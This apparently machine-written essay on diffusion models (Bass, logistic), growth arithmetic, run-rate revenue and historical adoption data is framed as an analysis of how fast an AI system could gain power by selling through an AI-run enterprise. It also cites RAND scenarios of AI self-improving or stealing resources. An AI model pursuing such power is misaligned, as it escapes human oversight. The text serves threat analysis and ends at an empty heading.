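# How fast products have spread and firms have grown, and what this implies for an AI-run enterprise

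## The question and the measures of growth

Diffusion is the spread of a product or technology through a population of possible users. Economists and marketing researchers have studied it for more than half a century, and they usually find an S-curve, in which cumulative adoption starts slowly, speeds up, then flattens as the market fills. Other economists study how companies grow, and they find that few firms keep growing very fast once they are large. Nearly all of this evidence comes from businesses that were run by people and sold to people.

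Both bodies of work bear on how far the pace of buyers, workers and rivals would limit an advanced AI system that tried to gain power by selling things. The system might sell on its own account or through an AI-run enterprise, meaning a business in which AI systems make the main decisions and do most of the work, whether or not humans own it. Buyers would have to hear of its products, try them and pay for them. Workers in the firms that bought them would have to change how they do their jobs. Rivals would copy what sold well and cut their prices.

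### Why the pace matters

An enterprise that gains power slowly gives others time to notice it, compete with it and, if need be, stop it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, presents this reasoning as one side of a dispute about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. On the gradual view, developers release each improvement and the world sees its effects before the next large advance arrives, so governments and researchers have years to build safety measures and adapt the rules. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines "gradual" to mean that economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

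*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), also from RAND, models what a leader could gain from that time. It tracks the gaps between a leading economy and a follower in AI quality, deployment and hardware over 20 years. The leader has a "decisive economic advantage" once its gains have compounded so far that the follower could not feasibly restore the balance in time to matter. In 2,024 simulated runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. This took about ten years on average where AI progress sped up further AI progress. It took longer in the 82 runs without that feedback, where the lead grew through wider deployment and reinvested earnings.

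Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer. A medium-strength package of restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware prevented the hundredfold gap in 67.5% of the slower runs but only 6.2% of the self-accelerating ones. Acting early also worked better than acting more strongly later. These percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the parameters, 82 runs is a small sample, and the model compares whole economies, so the percentages can't be used as odds for a company. The direction of the result might still apply to one.

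Selling products is only one way an AI system could gain power. Sarma and colleagues also describe a rapid view, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve sharply inside a laboratory before much of the economy has bought anything. A system in that position, or one that stole what it wanted, would not have to wait for customers, and its rise would not appear in adoption curves beforehand. The speed at which products spread and firms grow matters for scenarios in which AI gains power through the market.

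People disagree about how much the pace of adoption will limit AI's effects. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that this is because adoption sets the pace of technological change, and economic, social and infrastructure constraints slow adoption. According to Sarma and colleagues, proponents of fast diffusion argue that highly capable systems could adapt to each customer's organisation, learn on the job and remove obstacles to their own use, which would make the slow spread of earlier technologies a poor guide. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay from Forethought, considers whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. It concludes that this is plausible but unlikely, because the company would have to hold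 off rival AI developers, build an enormous stock of physical capital and escape government intervention.

### From sign-ups to economic power

Reports of fast growth draw on at least five different quantities, and a rise in one need not carry over to the next.

Sign-ups are accounts that people have opened at any time. The cumulative total never falls, even if everyone leaves. Active users are people who used the product in a given day, week or month. The choice of period matters, because somebody who opens an app once every three weeks will appear in most monthly counts but few weekly ones. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* shows how such counts can diverge. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, went from under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 to nearly 800 million by August. Between August and November its monthly users rose by 5%, while those of Google's Gemini rose by about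 30%. Yet in Epoch's poll of registered voters, 35% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Gemini. These results are compatible, since Gemini could have been catching up fast while still well behind.

Depth of use, meaning how often, for how many tasks and with how much reorganisation of work an adopter uses a technology, is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that average AI use has probably been rising, by an unclear amount. Dividing messages by users gives a crude measure. National Review quotes a research paper's figures of 700 million users and 18 billion messages a week for ChatGPT in July 2025, or about 26 messages per user per week, fewer than four a day. That average combines people who had reorganised their jobs around the chatbot with people who used it only occasionally.

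Heavy use does not guarantee a benefit either. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the research group METR in which experienced software developers worked 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up by 20%. Those tools are long out of date, but the trial is still a reason not to measure depth by asking users how much they gain.

Revenue is what customers pay. Market share is one firm's part of all spending on a type of product. Economic power is broader than either. It is command over resources that others need, and it shows in profit, capital, market share and control of supply. A firm can have high sales but less economic power than those sales suggest. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, increased its revenue from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, but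 went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to spending about $895 billion in the future, nearly all of it on computing. Those commitments could indicate strength, since few firms could obtain such contracts, or dependence on the suppliers.

An invented example shows how much the five measures can diverge. A start-up sells an AI bookkeeping assistant in a market where customers spend $20 billion a year. At first it has 100,000 accounts, and 10,000 of their owners pay $20 a month. Then a free version becomes popular. The new users use it lightly, and most don't pay. A large rival also adds a similar assistant to its own software, so the start-up cuts its price to $15. Each task costs the start-up 2.5 cents in computing.

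| Measure | At the start | A year later | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 100 |
| Weekly active users | 50,000 | 1,500,000 | 30 |
| Tasks per active user per week | 20 | 8 | 0.4 |
| Paying customers | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Revenue, at a yearly pace | $2.4 million | $18 million | 7.5 |
| Left after computing costs, at a yearly pace | $1.1 million | $2.4 million | 2.2 |
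| Share of the market | 0.012% | 0.09% | 7.5 |

The start-up could truthfully announce hundredfold growth, but its market share has risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The money it has left for wages, investment or influence has roughly doubled, to a sum too small to worry any competitor in a $20 billion market.

### The arithmetic of growth

Suppose a firm multiplies its size by the same factor g every year, so that g = 1.5 means growth of 50% a year. After t years it is g^t times its original size. Setting g^t equal to a target multiple R and taking logarithms gives the number of years the firm needs to grow R times:

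t = ln(R) / ln(g)

With R = 2 the formula gives the doubling time, ln(2) / ln(g).

| Yearly growth | g | Doubling time | Time to grow 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 7.3 years | 48 years |
| 26% | 1.26 | 3.0 years | 20 years |
| 100% | 2 | 1 year | 6.6 years |
| 200% | 3 | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 900% | 10 | 3.6 months | 2 years |

The 26% row matches Sytsma's benchmark, under which one economy must outgrow another by about 26 percentage points a year to go from equal income to 100 times the other's income in 20 years.

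Both formulas assume that g stays constant, but it seldom does. *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*, a Turkish report by Ekonomist on Anthropic's filing, records that the company's revenue grew by 132%, 144% and 47% in the first three quarters of 2026. Because these rates are quarterly, the formula gives doubling times in quarters, which convert to 2.3 months at the second quarter's rate and 5.4 months at the third's. Projecting the second quarter's growth forward would have given about $28 billion in revenue for the third quarter, but actual revenue was $17 billion. A doubling time describes the growth rate at one moment, so using it as a forecast requires a separate argument that the rate will last.

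### Recognised and run-rate revenue

Fast-growing companies tend to publicise run-rate revenue, which differs from the recognised revenue in their accounts. Recognised revenue is the sales a firm books for a past period under accounting rules. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a yearly figure. Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025) describes it as annual revenue "extrapolated from the current sales pace".

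A firm whose sales double every quarter might sell $1 million, $2 million, $4 million and then $8 million over a year. Its recognised revenue for the year is $15 million. Its run rate is $32 million if calculated as four times the last quarter's sales. If sales grew smoothly within the quarter, December alone brought in about $3.3 million, and twelve times that gives a run rate of nearly $40 million. All three figures accurately describe the same firm. A run rate is in effect a forecast of next year's revenue that assumes sales stay at their current level, so it is too low if the doubling continues and too high if customers leave.

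The gap is just as wide in practice. Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion on 30 September 2026 and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Financial Express reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee and roughly 5,300 employees, which implies revenue of about $35 billion over the twelve months to 30 September. Using the September run rate instead of that figure in a comparison with an older firm's annual sales would make Anthropic look about twice as large.

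No accounting standard defines how to calculate annualised revenue. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that some companies annualise recent revenue and others recent bookings (orders that customers have placed). According to AIFlow (2026), a second-hand source, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscription revenue by 12, and adds the two. Usage-based sales are more volatile because a customer can stop sending work to a model overnight, and the calculation counts one busy month 13 times.

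### Records and limits

The fastest product launch or revenue growth on record is the largest value in a sample drawn from past conditions, with the customers, distribution channels, managers and competitors of the time. It shows that such a speed is possible but does not rule out a higher one.

If 99 past launches and the next one all come from the same process, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the fastest, so the next launch has a 1 in 100 chance of setting a new record, whatever the distribution of speeds. This calculation doesn't show how large the new record might be, and it no longer holds if the process changes. AI-run sellers might change the process, but perhaps less than expected if buyers are the slow part.

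Expectations based on past conditions can fail quickly. In October 2025 Newsmax carried a Reuters report that Anthropic's internal best case for 2026 was a run rate of $26 billion. The company's run rate had passed $70 billion by the end of September 2026.

Something is a limit only if there is a reason why nothing could exceed it. A consumer product cannot have more users than there are people, and a firm cannot take in more than its buyers are able to spend. Other constraints are delays that could in principle be shortened, such as the months that a company spends approving a new supplier or that builders spend on a data centre. Much of the disagreement about AI-run enterprises is about which of these delays would become shorter.

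A base rate, unlike a record, measures how often an outcome occurred among comparable past cases. If 1,000 firms reached $100 million in sales and five of them grew another tenfold within three years, the base rate for that growth is 0.5%. Calculating it requires counting the other 995 firms, which a list of famous successes leaves out. It also requires deciding which cases are comparable. The estimated odds for an AI-run enterprise will depend on whether the comparison is with all firms, software firms or the AI developers of the past three years.

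The evidence on all these speeds includes mathematical models of adoption, such as the equation Frank Bass published in 1969, and long-run surveys of how households and firms adopted earlier technologies. User counts for the fastest-spreading consumer products and the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic show the record cases, and growth statistics for large samples of companies give the base rates. Trials in which AI systems have run small businesses are fewer and more recent, but they provide direct evidence about AI management.

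## Mathematical models of how products spread

### The logistic curve

Suppose that people take up a product only after coming across someone who already has it. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have it at a given time, and let r be the speed at which it spreads while almost nobody has it yet. The simplest model of this process is the logistic equation:

dF/dt = r × F × (1 − F)

The left-hand side is the rate at which F grows. It is proportional to F because adopters pass the product on, and to 1 − F because only people who don't yet have the product can adopt it. At first 1 − F is close to 1, so adoption grows almost exponentially and doubles every ln(2)/r years. Later, more of the people whom adopters meet already have the product. New adoptions per year peak when half the market has adopted and then decline, which gives the cumulative curve its S shape.

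The percentage growth rate of F is r × (1 − F), so it falls from the beginning. The slowdown is hard to see at first, because growth is still at 99% of r when 1% of the market has adopted and at 90% of r when 10% has. Two products with very different final market sizes can therefore grow at similar rates for years.

Other equations produce S-curves too. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025), which models the adoption of AI agents, lists several, including the Gompertz curve. On that curve, adoption grows fastest when about 37% of the market has adopted, then levels off more gradually.

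The logistic equation can't explain how a product gets its first adopter, because growth is zero when F is zero.

### Deriving the Bass model

The marketing researcher Frank Bass solved this problem by adding a second route to adoption. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), he assumed that outside influences such as advertising lead some people to adopt no matter how few others have, and that the influence of earlier adopters leads more people to do so.

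Let f be the rate of new adoption, dF/dt, as a share of the eventual market. Dividing f by 1 − F gives the hazard rate, which is the rate at which people who have not yet adopted do so now. The Bass model makes this a straight line in F:

f / (1 − F) = p + qF

The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate of adoption that does not depend on how many have already adopted. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how strongly earlier adopters bring in later ones. If p is 0.03 a year and q is 0.38, the hazard rate is 3% a year at launch and 22% a year once half the market has adopted. Setting p to zero gives the logistic equation again.

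*Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, a textbook chapter, solves the equation as follows. Multiplying both sides by 1 − F gives

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Moving everything that contains F to one side, and splitting the fraction in two, gives

[1/(p + q)] × [q/(p + qF) + 1/(1 − F)] dF = dt

Each part integrates to a logarithm. Since nobody has adopted at launch, F is 0 when t is 0, which fixes the constant of integration:

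ln[(p + qF) / (p(1 − F))] = (p + q)t

This form is convenient for finding when adoption reaches a given share. Solving it for F gives the S-curve itself:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t))

The peak of new adoption also follows. The product (p + qF)(1 − F) is largest when F = (q − p)/(2q), a little under half the market if q is much larger than p. Putting that share into the logarithmic equation gives the time of the peak:

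t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

If q is smaller than p, adoption is fastest on the first day. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, gives blockbuster films as an example.

Multiplying these shares by the market potential, m, which is the number of people or firms that will ever adopt, gives the number of adopters. Cumulative adopters are m × F(t), and new adopters per year are m × f(t).

Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and then used it to forecast sales of colour televisions. According to INFORMS's *Who Is Frank M. Bass?*, manufacturers had built capacity for fourteen million sets, while Bass predicted that sales would peak in 1968 at around seven million or slightly less. A manufacturer who extended the recent growth rate would not have predicted a peak.

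### Average values and a worked example

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications from 15 articles. Researchers usually quote its averages of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year. The applications cover fewer than 213 separate products because several researchers had reused the same data.

With these values, q/p is 12.7 and p + q is 0.41. New adoption peaks after ln(12.7)/0.41, or 6.2 years. Half the market has adopted after about 6.5 years, and adoption takes 9.5 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The table shows the effect of making either or both coefficients ten times as large.

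| Years until | p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | p ten times larger | q ten times larger | Both ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of new adoption | 6.19 | 0.35 | 1.26 | 0.62 |
| 10% have adopted | 2.25 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 50% have adopted | 6.55 | 1.74 | 1.27 | 0.66 |
| 90% have adopted | 11.76 | 4.50 | 1.84 | 1.18 |
| From 10% to 90% | 9.50 | 4.17 | 1.13 | 0.95 |

A tenfold rise in p makes the start much faster, but the later part of the market still takes years. If q rises tenfold instead, the product starts more slowly but then spreads very rapidly through everyone else. Rapid adoption in the first few months could therefore come from a large p, and the rest of the market may not follow quickly.

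The time at which new adoptions peak is a poor measure of speed by itself. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* shows that when q/p is below about 3.6, raising q makes the peak come later, even though more people have adopted by every date. The peak comes later because the extra imitation adds so many buyers in the middle of the process.

Real products vary widely around the averages. *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion* (Van den Bulte and Stremersch, 2003) covers 293 published estimates for 52 consumer durables in 28 countries. The mean of p was 0.027, but a few products with high values pulled it well above the median of 0.012. The middle 80% of estimates ran from 0.001 to 0.083 for p and from 0.128 to 0.690 for q. A product with median p and q would take 8.4 years to reach half its market. One at the top of both ranges would take three years, and one at the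 bottom of both would take 38.

These samples are a poor match for AI software. Van den Bulte and Stremersch chose durables because their price is high enough to make buyers hesitate, whereas a free chatbot requires no purchase. More than half of their estimates are for colour televisions, video recorders and mobile phones. Lilien and colleagues also warn of a success bias, since past data mostly describe products that succeeded, so a forecaster who applies average values to a new product is assuming that it won't fail.

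### What a seller can change

The basic model has no price or advertising in it, which seems odd for a model of sales. Bass, Krishnan and Jain (1994), in *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables*, added them through a multiplier, x(t):

f / (1 − F) = (p + qF) × x(t)

In Lilien and colleagues' version, x(t) equals 1, plus a coefficient times the percentage fall in price since the last period, plus another coefficient times any percentage rise in advertising. If the price coefficient is 1 and the seller cuts the price by 20% every year, x stays at 1.2. Every stage then takes 1/1.2 as long, and the product in the worked example reaches half its market after 5.5 years.

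This example also shows why the basic model fits. If price and advertising change at a steady percentage rate, x is constant, and the fitted p and q include its effect. Old estimates of p and q therefore already reflect the usual price cuts and advertising of their day. An AI-run enterprise whose costs fell much faster than those of past manufacturers could have higher coefficients without any change in how people respond to prices.

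Muller and Peres write in *Innovation Diffusion* that the generalised model has a weakness because it relies on percentage changes. A firm that keeps advertising at a very high level gets the same x as one that keeps it at a low level. They also report that the two versions fit similarly well in studies comparing them, so the generalised model's good fit is weak evidence that its account of prices and advertising is right.

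Sellers have the most direct control over p, through advertising, free samples and sales staff. Muller and Peres describe work by Horsky and Simon (1983) in which each extra dollar of advertising raises p by less than the one before. Under that assumption, raising p tenfold would take at least ten times the advertising. Horsky and Simon concluded that a firm should advertise most at launch, then rely more on adopters to bring in new buyers. Robinson and Lakhani (1975) reached a similar result for prices: a low initial price can pay off because early buyers bring in later ones, even if production costs will fall to a tenth of their starting level.

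A seller's influence on q is less direct. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, explain that besides word of mouth, q can include network externalities, where a product becomes more useful as others adopt it, and social signals, where people infer status or group membership from who owns it. A firm can design a product so that users benefit from inviting colleagues, but it can't easily make a hospital trust another hospital's results after a week.

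The time between a product's development and its launch might also affect how it spreads. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that consumer durables with a longer gap had a lower p and a later peak in sales. This is a correlation, and products that are hard to sell may also take longer to bring to market, so faster development by AI would not necessarily raise p.

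### Market size and successive generations

The number of people who will ever want a product matters as much as how fast they adopt it. With the average p and q and a potential market of 10 million, a product gets its first million adopters after 2.25 years. With the same coefficients and a potential market of 100 million, it gets them in just under four months, because it needs only 1% of the market. Raising p tenfold in the smaller market would have nearly the same effect, since either change makes new adoption at launch, p × m, ten times higher. A product may therefore reach a million users in record time because its potential market is large, as it is for a free product with a worldwide audience.

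Market potential can also change over time. According to Lilien and colleagues, researchers have modeled it as a function of price, uncertainty about the technology's performance and growth in the target population. An AI-run enterprise that halved its price might gain more from the buyers who could now afford the product than from any increase in speed.

The basic model assumes that adopters never leave, so it describes sign-ups better than active users. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a version that subtracts a constant fraction of current adopters in each period. With the average p and q, active use would level off at about 54% of m if one in five adopters left each year and could later return.

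A firm can also launch a new generation of its product before the old one has filled its market. Norton and Bass (1987), whose formulas Langrené and colleagues reproduce, let the new generation win over some users of the old one and also attract people who never bought it. Write F₁ for the S-curve of the old generation and F₂ for that of the new one, which starts at its own launch. Let b₁ and b₂ be the market potential that each generation adds, multiplied by how often its users buy. Then sales of each are:

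Old generation: b₁F₁(1 − F₂)

New generation: F₂(b₂ + b₁F₁)

Adding the two lines gives b₁F₁ + b₂F₂, one S-curve stacked on another. Suppose the first generation has a potential of 10 million users, and a second adds 15 million five years later. Both have the average p and q, and each user buys once a year.

| Years after first launch | Old generation (millions) | New generation (millions) | Total (millions) |
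|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 13.1 |
| 15 | 1.8 | 20.1 | 21.9 |

The total quadruples between years 5 and 10 even though neither generation spreads faster than an average durable good. Frequent releases could similarly keep a firm's total growing steeply for a long time, as long as each release added new buyers or new uses. If the second generation only replaced the first, b₂ would be zero and the total would level off at 10 million.

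Norton and Bass found that their model worked best when p and q stayed the same across generations and only market potential grew. Muller and Peres discuss the apparent conflict between this result and other studies, which find that diffusion has sped up over the decades. Their work with Stremersch (2009) on 12 product categories suggests an explanation. Later generations had similar coefficients but a shorter wait before takeoff, when rapid growth begins. The wait shortened with calendar time, not with the change of generation. The Bass model leaves out the slow period before takeoff, so two products with the same p and q can still differ by years in how long they take to reach it.

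### Imitation or differences between buyers

An S-curve can arise even when no buyer copies another. Van den Bulte and Stremersch describe a case in which each household has a maximum price and buys as soon as the actual price falls below it. The price falls by about 10% each period. Few households have a very high or very low maximum and many have one in between, so cumulative purchases form an S-curve. When Van den Bulte and Stremersch fitted the Bass model to these hypothetical purchases, they got a q/p ratio of 6 when households' maximum prices were fairly equal and 20 when those prices were more unequal. An analyst who saw only the sales figures would have wrongly inferred strong imitation.

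Van den Bulte and Stremersch point to a model by Bemmaor (1994) that includes only differences in people's tendency to buy. For certain parameter values its equation is identical to Bass's, so a better statistical fit can't show whether a product spread through imitation or because of these differences.

They therefore compared their 293 estimates across countries. If income differences matter, q/p should be higher where incomes are more unequal, and it was. If imitation matters, q/p should be higher in cultures that put more weight on status and group membership, and it was, at least for products without competing technical standards. The ratio was also expected to be higher in cultures that dislike uncertainty, because people there might wait for others to go first, but it was lower. Overall, both income differences and imitation seem to matter. The comparison is not very strong, however,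 because 210 of the estimates come from the United States and only 83 from the other 27 countries.

Peres and colleagues defend the Bass framework by pointing out that it never specified how earlier adopters influence later ones, so network externalities and social signals fit it as well as word of mouth does. This is a good reply to the criticism that researchers have overrated word of mouth, but it does not address explanations based on income differences, in which earlier adopters do not influence later ones.

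Why buyers wait affects how much an AI-run enterprise could speed up adoption. If they are mostly waiting for a lower price, an enterprise with very low costs could reach them quickly by cutting its price. If they are waiting to see how the product works out for others, a price cut would help less, because others need time to gain that experience. Subsidising the first customers also makes more sense in the second case, since those customers will bring in others.

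### Why early forecasts go wrong

Forecasters have to estimate m, p and q from sales so far. Bass's original method rewrites the model as a relation between new sales, s, and cumulative sales, S:

s = pm + (q − p)S − (q/m)S²

An ordinary regression of s on S and S² gives three coefficients, from which the forecaster can calculate m, p and q. The estimate of the ceiling, m, depends on the squared term. While S is small compared with m, that term is tiny, and random variation in sales can easily hide it.

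One hypothetical product has the average coefficients and a potential market of 10 million. Another has p = 0.003, q = 0.353 and a potential market of 100 million.

| Cumulative adopters | Market of 10 million | Market of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 358,000 | 359,000 |
| After 2 years | 851,000 | 867,000 |
| After 3 years | 1.51 million | 1.58 million |
| After 10 years | 8.1 million | 22.4 million |
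| Eventually | 10 million | 100 million |

After three years the products differ by about 5%, well within ordinary measurement error, even though one market is ten times the size of the other.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) measured the resulting errors in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*. They re-estimated the model for twelve innovations as later data came in. On average, for each 10% rise in observed penetration, the estimate of m rose by about 5% and that of p by 15%, while that of q fell by 10%. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had already adopted. The data contained too little information to estimate three parameters reliably. A wrong model could not be the cause, because the estimates drifted in much the same way on data simulated from a true Bass process. In conditions typical of marketing, the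 method could underestimate m and p by 20% and overestimate q by 30%.

Because of these biases, a forecaster working from a short series will tend to overestimate how fast a product will spread and underestimate the size of its market. Published averages of q could also be too high, since many of them come from short series. Van den Bulte and Stremersch found that extending a series from 10 to 20 years was associated with a 60% to 75% lower q/p ratio.

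Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, showed that estimates of q can also drift upward as data arrive, when adoption has a longer late tail than the Bass curve allows. Van den Bulte and Stremersch regard this as the exception among consumer durables. Bemmaor and Lee also tried a more flexible model. On real data, it forecast the next period better than the Bass model did, but its accuracy fell faster when forecasting two and three periods ahead.

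Forecast errors can be large before the inflection point, where new adoption peaks. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compared five models of household solar adoption by how well they forecast quarters not used to estimate them. The Bass model was the worst of the five, missing by 47% on average. The best model, which represented each household's decision and its expectations about the future, missed by 16%. The paper attributes the Bass model's poor result to adoption being at an early stage and not yet following an S shape.

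*Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* fits 35 quarters of iPhone sales and estimates a market potential of 2.08 billion, with a peak 35.8 quarters after launch, almost exactly where the data end. The estimate of p × m is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. The sales figures also include people replacing an old iPhone, whom the fit treats as new adopters, so the market potential shouldn't be read as a number of people.

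*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) fitted Gompertz curves to several technologies and found the highest growth constant for language models. Their early adoption has clearly been fast, but the constant also depends on the curve's ceiling, which is hard to estimate from early data.

Several methods partly address this problem. Lilien and colleagues recommend estimating m separately, for instance from a survey of purchase intentions, so that sales data only have to determine p and q. Sultan and colleagues combine averages from past products with the new product's first sales, which keeps a few noisy observations from dominating the forecast. Kohli and colleagues improved early forecasts by including the time from development to launch. Langrené and colleagues cite evidence that a genetic algorithm, which searches many combinations of the parameters,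 can give unbiased estimates from sales before the peak. The first three methods need information beyond early sales. The genetic algorithm doesn't, but no search method can recover m if the sales data don't yet reflect it. For a product unlike any before it, surveys and past averages may also be poor guides.

### No upper limit on speed

The Bass model limits the number of adopters to m but does not limit how fast they adopt, because p and q can take any positive value. Multiplying both by ten divides the time to reach any level of adoption by ten, as the last column of the first table shows, and multiplying them by a thousand would divide it by a thousand. A q above 1 is not unusual, because its value depends on the unit of time. The q of 3.8 a year in the worked example is the same as 0.32 a month.

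Published estimates don't establish a maximum either. Van den Bulte and Stremersch deleted any estimate in which p or q was negative or greater than 1, which removed nine of 302. This was a reasonable way to exclude failed fits, but their sample therefore could not have contained a product with a q of 3.8 a year. Mahajan, Muller and Bass (1995), in *Diffusion of New Products*, call the model an "empirical generalization", a pattern that has recurred across many products and countries. Such a pattern makes speeds far outside the usual range surprising but doesn't rule them out.

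*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds only a few quantitative models of how AI spreads. One comes from a study of a single American higher-education institution, where adoption ran 2.34 times faster than classical benchmarks. If p and q both rose by that factor, the average product would reach half its market in 2.8 years instead of 6.55. Whether they could rise much further depends on how quickly buyers can learn about a product, test it and pay for it, and the Bass equation has no separate terms for these steps.

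## Long-run data and surveys on how quickly technologies spread

### Corn, coal and steel

*The Diffusion of Hybrid Seed Corn in Two Iowa Communities* (1943), one of the earliest field studies of diffusion, recorded the steps that the Bass equation leaves out. For the study, the rural sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed 259 farmers about hybrid corn, which had reached the area in the late 1920s. Hybrids yielded around 20% more than ordinary corn, but a farmer had to buy new seed every year instead of saving some from the harvest. About 10% of the farmers had adopted hybrids by 1933, 40% by 1936 and all but two by 1941.

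About half the farmers had first heard of hybrid corn from a seed salesman, but when Ryan and Gross asked what had persuaded them, more named neighbours than salesmen. On average, farmers adopted hybrids about nine years after first hearing of them. They usually started with a small plot, then took three or four years to plant all their corn land with hybrids. Part of this delay arose because corn allows only one trial a year. A firm can test an AI tool in a week, so the nine years are a poor guide to software, but firms may be just as inclined to try a product on a small scale before relying on it.

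In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in different parts of the United States. This share reflects both how many farmers had adopted hybrid seed and how much of their corn land they planted with it. In Iowa the share rose from 10% to 90% in about four years. Alabama did not reach 10% until the late 1940s, and the share then rose about half as fast. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each growing region, and they started with the regions where they expected to sell the most seed at the least cost. Once seed was on sale, farmers adopted it faster where it added more to their profits. An enterprise whose AI systems developed products quickly could by itself shorten the wait before a product goes on sale, but it would have to offer buyers a larger gain to speed up adoption after that.

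Edwin Mansfield found slower adoption among large companies. *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961) follows twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways, including continuous mining machines and diesel locomotives. An innovation took 7.8 years on average to reach half of the major firms in its industry, with a range of 0.9 to 15 years. Several took 20 years or more to reach all of them. Innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and when they required a smaller investment. Mansfield counted a firm as an adopter from its first use of an innovation, so a railway with one diesel locomotive was included.

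Everett Rogers drew on the corn study and many others in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which divides adopters into five groups by when they adopt. The first 2.5% are "innovators", the next 13.5% "early adopters", the next 34% the "early majority", the next 34% the "late majority" and the last 16% "laggards". The boundaries come from cutting a bell curve at whole standard deviations from the average adoption date. The groups are a convention, and nobody can place a new product's buyers in them without knowing how many people will eventually adopt.

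### Adoption lags across countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn use data on 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003 to estimate adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. Because records of first use are often missing, they infer the lag from the shape of the later adoption curve. The average lag was 45 years, but it was much shorter for recent technologies. Steamships and motor ships took around a century to reach the average country, while the internet took roughly a decade.

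Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) separates the lag before a technology reaches a country from how intensively the country eventually uses it. Across 25 technologies over two centuries, poor countries' lags moved closer to those of rich countries, but the gap in intensity of use widened. The paper's model attributes about 80% of the divergence in incomes between rich and poor countries since 1820 to these two changes. That percentage depends on the model's assumptions, but the underlying pattern is easier to accept, and it means that a technology can arrive faster without people using it more.

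Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request, seems to follow the same pattern so far. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million conversations with Claude from more than 150 countries. It divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a value of 1 means average use per person. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.57, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. People in all these countries could use Claude within three years of ChatGPT's release, a very short lag by Comin and Hobijn's standard, yet use per person was more than 20 times higher in Singapore than in Nigeria. The index covers one company's product, and its data are from August 2025, so the gap in all AI use could be smaller.

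Microsoft's AI Economy Institute uses a broader measure, the share of people who used any generative AI product in a given period. It adjusts anonymised records of device activity for Microsoft's market share, internet access and population. It estimated that 16.3% of the world's population used these products in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half. The rate was 24.7% of working-age people in richer countries and 14.1% in the rest, and the gap had grown.

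### Takeoff and acceleration

Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied the early period when a new product sells slowly. Their paper *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997) covers 31 types of consumer durable in the United States and defines takeoff as the first large jump in sales. Among products that eventually took off, those introduced before the Second World War took an average of about 18 years to do so, while later ones took about six. At takeoff, a typical post-war product had reached only 1.7% of its potential market, and its price had fallen to 63% of its launch level.

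Later products also spread faster after takeoff, according to Christophe Van den Bulte's *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (2000), which studied 31 household electrical goods sold in the United States between 1923 and 1996. He measured speed only after a product had reached 5% of households, so the result does not depend on when the product was invented or launched. A product that reached 5% in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual market, compared with 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980.

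Diffusion had therefore become about twice as fast in 34 years, an increase of roughly 2% a year. Van den Bulte could explain nearly all of the change by higher purchasing power, changes in the population and a different mix of products. Extending the trend to AI requires checking whether those causes apply. Household income matters less for a free chatbot than for a refrigerator, and buyers of AI software are often firms.

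### Factories and the electric motor

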